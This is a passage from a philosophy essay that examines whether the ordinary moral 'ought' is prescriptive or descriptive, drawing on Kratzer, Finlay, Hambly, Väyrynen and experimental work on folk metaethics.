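"Mara ought not to lie" is true under all three standards, because she lies only in world 3.

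The ranking is needed because people often ask what ought to happen after something has already gone wrong. Menéndez-Benito explains this in lecture notes on Kratzer. Suppose John has stolen a car. If we consider only worlds in which he stole it and nobody ever breaks the law, there are none. It is then trivially true that he returns the car in all of them, and equally true that he sets fire to it in all of them. If we instead rank the worlds in which he stole the car by how well people obey the law, the ones in which he returns it rank higher.

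Linguists and philosophers still argue over the details. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), which builds on Kratzer's work, deals with a puzzle about miners. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. If you don't know which shaft they are in, it seems you ought to block neither. Yet it also seems that if they are in A you ought to block A, and if they are in B you ought to block B. So what you ought to do seems to depend on what you know as well as on the standard.

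An "ought" can be relative to almost any standard. Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, mentions moral norms, private goals, good sportsmanship and the rules of a secret club. Väyrynen adds the 1911 Boy Scouts Handbook and how excited his cat gets.

On this account, "ought" contributes only the idea of ranking highly, which is not prescriptive. "Mara ought to tell the buyer", said about the law, reports what the law favours, so it is descriptive by Tisthammer's test. But Tisthammer's claim concerns only the *moral* "ought", which may or may not be descriptive on this account. Moral claims are descriptive if speakers rank worlds by the moral code of their village, but if speakers rank them by the *correct* moral standards, the claims are descriptive only if "correct" is. Kratzer does not try to settle this, and leaves duty and goodness unanalysed. Tisthammer therefore needs evidence about which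 standard people have in mind when they talk about morality.

People's disagreements are some evidence of what they mean by "ought". Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, describes a well-known challenge to the view that each speaker's context supplies the standard. On that view, a conservative ranks worlds by conservative standards and a progressive by progressive ones, so they talk past each other when they argue about whether abortion is wrong. But they seem to disagree, which suggests that both mean to invoke the same standard, whatever it turns out to be. This counts against the village-code reading, but it doesn't show that the shared standard is prescriptive, since two utilitarians can also disagree about what maximises happiness.

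### An "ought" for every end

Stephen Finlay goes further than Kratzer and tries to explain every "ought" without normative terms. His theory is a direct rival to folk moral semantics because he intends it to capture what ordinary speakers already mean, not to revise it (Finlay 2009, *Oughts and Ends*).

He starts from predictions. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means roughly that rain is more likely than the alternatives. He then takes "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" to mean that, given that Max evades arrest, he is more likely to have mingled than to have done anything else.

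This seems backwards, since what Max ought to do shouldn't depend on what he is likely to do. Finlay answers by treating all of Max's options as equally likely to be chosen. Suppose mingling works 60% of the time, slipping out the back 30% and staying put 10%. If Max tried each a hundred times, he would escape a hundred times in all, sixty of them by mingling. So, given that he escaped, he most likely mingled, and the most effective means is the one he ought to take.

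Finlay thinks moral claims have the same meaning, with the end left unspoken. "Citizens ought not to condone torture" might mean that they ought not to condone it *in order that innocent people do not suffer*. If everyone in the conversation cares about that end, the claim will matter to them.

The difficult case is a listener who doesn't care about the end. We still tell Grover that he ought to brush his teeth even after he says that his health means nothing to him. Finlay's explanation is that people normally leave an end unstated in conversation only when everyone present shares it. Someone who leaves it unstated when the listener plainly doesn't share it is talking as if he did, which is a way of demanding that he share it. A parent does the same by saying "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" to a child who has just belched. On this account, the force of a moral "ought"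 is real, but it comes from saying it to someone and not from what the word means.

If Finlay is right, the ordinary "ought" is descriptive, and the argument from prescriptivity does not establish moral non-naturalism. His theory also has the advantage of explaining predictions, advice and moral claims with a single meaning of "ought".

Finlay's account is less convincing about people who are not talking to anyone. Someone lying awake wondering whether she ought to report a colleague is not making a demand on a listener. Finlay can say that she is asking which choice would serve some end she cares about. But she may be wondering which of her ends to give up, and he denies that there is an "ought" independent of any end for her to be asking about.

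Claims about ultimate ends cause a related problem. The unspoken end of "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" might be that innocent people do not suffer, which would make the claim a tautology. Finlay replies that tautologies can be useful in conversation, as "It ain't over till it's over" is, though he admits that this reading is speculative. The reading seems to misdescribe what people believe, since someone who thought that the suffering of innocent people didn't matter would be making a terrible moral mistake, not denying a tautology.

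### Advice

Hambly (2022), in *Advice for Analytic Naturalists*, tests Finlay's theory, and others that define normative words in non-normative terms, against the way people give advice. The test relies on two claims about sincere advice:

- You cannot sincerely advise people to do what you believe they ought not to do.
- When you advise people to do something, you do so because you take some fact to be a reason for them to do it.

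In later work, Finlay held that to recommend an action is to draw someone's attention to it, ostensibly intending to motivate them to do it in pursuit of their own ends. Hambly imagines a billionaire who will pay you a fortune if you can get a friend to do something for the sake of her own ends, although you believe it would be a terrible mistake for her. You could do everything Finlay describes without sincerely advising her, because you don't believe she has reason to do it.

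Hambly then argues that no non-normative belief can replace this one. On Finlay's theory, a reason is a fact that explains why an action would make some end more likely, and in advice the relevant end is one that the listener desires. But you might urge a patient to take a medicine that will give her many years of healthy life, even if she has told you that she wants nothing it would bring. You might also advise people to do something because it is morally best, without thinking about their desires. Hambly thinks that for any non-normative definition of "reason" a naturalist proposes, we can imagine someone giving advice without believing that the listener has a reason in that sense.

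Hambly's argument avoids a common reply to Moore, that a correct definition may not be obvious to people who use the word. It relies on what speakers do with the concept, not on whether a definition seems right to them. But a naturalist could say that people who give advice have the relevant belief without realising it, so the argument is better at shifting the burden of proof than at settling the question.

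Also, Hambly is discussing what people ought to do all things considered, and the claim about advice is less plausible for the moral "ought". A lawyer can believe that a client morally ought to confess and sincerely advise him to say nothing. Tisthammer's argument is about the moral "ought", so Hambly's argument supports it only indirectly.

### "You ought to, but don't"

"You ought to stop smoking, but don't" sounds odd, as if the speaker were giving advice and taking it back. A prescriptivist like Hare can explain this by holding that "You ought to stop" entails the command "Stop", so the speaker has issued two conflicting commands. The oddity suggests that telling people what to do is part of what "ought" means.

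Mandelkern, in *Practical Moore Sentences*, discusses a similar sentence, "You must close your door, but I don't know whether you will". This is odd too, although it seems acceptable to give an order when you aren't sure the person will obey. He suggests that people who give orders have to act as if they believed they would be obeyed. On this explanation, the oddity comes from the act of ordering. The oddity is weaker with "ought", since "You ought to close your door, but I don't know whether you will" sounds fine.

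Moore noticed that it is strange to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Both parts could be true, so the sentence isn't contradictory. It is strange because people who say that it is raining normally believe it. A sentence can therefore sound odd even if its two halves don't conflict in meaning.

How odd "You ought to, but don't" sounds also depends on which standard the "ought" refers to. "Legally you ought to declare it, but don't" is shady advice, but its meaning is clear. "Morally you ought to own up, but don't" sounds cynical but still makes sense. "All things considered you ought to own up, but don't" is baffling. If a command were part of the meaning of "ought", adding "legally" or "morally" should not make so much difference.

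Väyrynen collects cases in which people use "ought" without committing themselves to anything. One is "I ought to finish grading. I have absolutely no intention to do so, though." Another is a lawyer who tells a client what the client is legally obliged to report and adds that the client may prefer to conceal it. Väyrynen also quotes an example from Alex Silk, in which a speaker says that Ernie ought to be home by ten, calls Ernie's parents stupid and adds that the speaker would stay out in his place. These speakers are using "ought" literally and correctly.

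He argues that a word's conventional features don't disappear easily. "Tummy" is a word for talking to small children, and it keeps that association even when an adult uses it at a gastroenterologist's. The practical force of "ought", by contrast, comes and goes with the context.

He considers two ways to save the idea that the force belongs to the meaning:

- *Uses without commitment might report other people's commitments.* But a novelist can invent a value system and say what people ought to do according to it, although nobody has ever accepted it.
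- *"Ought" might have two meanings, one with practical force and one without.* But nothing in the form of the word or the sentence marks the difference, and hearers work out which use is intended from what they know about the speaker and the situation.

Väyrynen thinks the force more likely arises as it does with "This knife is sharp". When a hard loaf needs slicing, saying this can convey that the speaker is ready to use the knife, although that isn't part of what the words mean. He doesn't fully work out this explanation. *The practicality of moral language and dynamic descriptivism* (2026) also argues that a descriptive account of moral language can explain its practical side by how moral utterances work in conversation.

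In his earlier paper on naturalism, Väyrynen makes the stronger claim that no English word is normative by convention alone, if "normative" means having the special authority that non-naturalists care about. On his view, there are only words that people can use normatively.

This is a serious problem for Hare, but less of one for non-naturalists. They need moral claims to *assert* something more than descriptive, which is different from committing the speaker to act. Väyrynen also allows that people have concepts with a special practical role and sometimes use "ought" to express them. But his cases do rule out a quick argument from how forceful "ought" sounds to what it means.

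They also make the label "folk moral semantics" harder to justify. John Broome thinks philosophers can pick out one central practical "ought" and need not worry about how fluid the word is in common English. This is reasonable for someone who wants to study that "ought". But Tisthammer says people ordinarily use that "ought" in moral talk, and has to show that they do.

### Experiments on inferring "ought" from "is"

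Psychologists have found that people readily infer what ought to be from what is the case, and tend to treat what is typical as good. In *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian (2016) propose that this happens because people explain common practices by the built-in features of the things involved. For instance, people might think we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook the history of the custom. If roses are suited to the occasion, giving them seems to be the right thing to do. The results of their five studies, with 629 children and adults in all, supported this explanation, including in young children.

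*Deontic Introduction*, by Shira Elqayam and colleagues (2015), reports five experiments. Participants read statements such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam" and rated how strongly it followed that Lisa should buy the booklet. People tended to conclude that she should do it when the outcome was good and that she should not when it was bad. Extra information that interfered with the link between the action and the outcome weakened the conclusion. A 2017 follow-up paper reported that such information also weakened utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, but had little effect on judgements based on existing duties.

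The experiments measure which conclusions people find reasonable, not what the words mean, so they don't establish that ordinary people see no gap between "is" and "ought", or that the folk "ought" is descriptive. People who see smoke infer that there is a fire, although "smoke" doesn't mean "fire". Participants may have assumed that Lisa ought to try to pass, which someone who uses a prescriptive "ought" can do as easily as anyone else. Extra information can cancel the conclusion, which suggests that it didn't follow from the meaning of the premise alone.

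The booklet example isn't moral, either. "Lisa should buy the booklet" is naturally read as a hypothetical ought, which Tisthammer agrees is descriptive. Finlay's theory predicts the inference directly, but so does any theory on which this "should" is about means and ends.

### Experiments on whether morality is objective

Other experiments test whether people think moral claims are objectively true. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave participants statements of fact, moral claims, social conventions and matters of taste. Participants said whether each was true, false or a matter of opinion. They then learned that someone else disagreed, and said whether that person was mistaken or neither of them had to be. People treated moral claims as almost as objective as factual ones, and as much more objective than conventions or tastes. But the answers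 varied a great deal between moral claims. Participants were far more willing to call it true that robbing a bank is wrong than to call a claim about abortion true.

Later researchers questioned the method. People might say that neither side need be mistaken because they are unsure or want to be tolerant, rather than because they think there is no objective truth. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a survey to avoid such problems and got a very different result. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant beliefs of their culture.

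In *An Empirical Argument against Moral Non-Cognitivism*, Pölzler and Wright used the same kind of research to ask whether ordinary people think that moral sentences aim to represent how things morally are. Their participants mostly thought so. This supports the non-naturalist against Hare and Gibbard, but not against naturalists and error theorists, who also think that moral sentences aim to do this.

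Lance Bush and David Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most participants in such surveys don't interpret the questions as researchers intend. If they are right, the conflicting results may be due more to the questions than to what people think of morality.

Even a perfect measure of objectivity would not measure prescriptivity, because people could combine their answers to the two questions in any way:

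| | The moral "ought" is prescriptive | The moral "ought" is descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths are objective | Non-naturalists who use the argument | Someone who thinks that "wrong" means "harmful" |
| Moral truths depend on people's beliefs | Someone who thinks that we really ought to do whatever our culture approves of, and that "ought" doesn't mean "is approved of" | Someone who thinks that "wrong" means "forbidden by my culture" |

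Goodwin and Darley's results therefore don't support folk moral semantics, and Pölzler and Wright's don't refute it. The survey results matter more to Tisthammer's further claim about reasons, because that claim relies on moral objectivism to make the moral "ought" independent of people's goals.

A more direct experiment could borrow Heathwood's test. Participants would read about an act along with every relevant descriptive fact, including who was hurt, what the law and local custom required, and what everyone wanted. They would then read about someone who accepts all these facts but denies that anyone ought to have acted differently. If participants said that this person understood the word "ought" but was morally mistaken, that would be evidence that none of these facts gives the word's meaning. Saying that the person was misusing the word would instead be evidence for a descriptive meaning.

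A naturalist could still reply that such a result concerns only the descriptions in the story. An analytic naturalist like Jackson expects the right description to be too complicated for anyone to recognise. Speakers can also use a word well without being good judges of what it means, as Dowell argued in discussing Moral Twin Earth.

### Whether everyday meaning binds the theorist

Even if the evidence showed that ordinary people use a prescriptive "ought", a naturalist could accept this and propose a better meaning, as Railton does for "a person's good".

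Scientists often keep a word after giving up part of what they used it to mean. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and for a long time chemists thought of atoms as indivisible. Physicists kept the word after they split the atom, because atoms still explained most of what chemists had used them to explain. By contrast, when chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that things were supposed to release when they burned, they did not use the word for oxygen. A naturalist thinks that "ought" is like "atom", and that we can drop the idea that no description captures an obligation while keeping everything else, including the blame, the advice and the concern for other people.

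This proposal is attractive to anyone who shares Mackie's doubts. If nothing in the world corresponds to the ordinary "ought", we have to either revise the word's meaning or say that nobody has ever done anything wrong.

The non-naturalist replies that the revision changes the subject. The two sides may then talk past each other, as Tisthammer warns. Unlike the revision of "atom", this one leaves the old question open. Once physicists had split the atom, nobody still wanted to know whether they had missed some other thing, the *real* atom. But if we decide that "You ought to do it" will now mean "It would do the most good", people can still ask whether to do what would do the most good, and they would soon need a new word to ask what they used to ask with "ought".

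*Against Schmought* (2021) gives a further reason to think that revising "ought" is not just a choice of words. It discusses Eklund's idea of "normative counterparts", which are concepts that play the same role in people's decisions as "ought" but apply to different acts. The paper argues that having and applying some normative concepts involves commitments in attitude that make it irrational to tolerate such rivals. If you are committed to doing what you ought to do, you can't rationally regard a rival "ought" that applies to different acts as an equally good guide. So a naturalist whose new "ought" would guide people to different acts is asking them to live differently, and they can reasonably ask why they ought to.

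The naturalist could answer this with a definition that picks out the same acts as before. Such a definition gives people nothing new to do, so it avoids the objection about rivals. Or the naturalist could say that the old question has no answer because it is about a kind of fact that does not exist. The charge of changing the subject would then be much weaker, since chemists also changed the subject when they stopped talking about phlogiston. But a naturalist who says this has given up the claim that people's moral beliefs, as they ordinarily understand them, are true.
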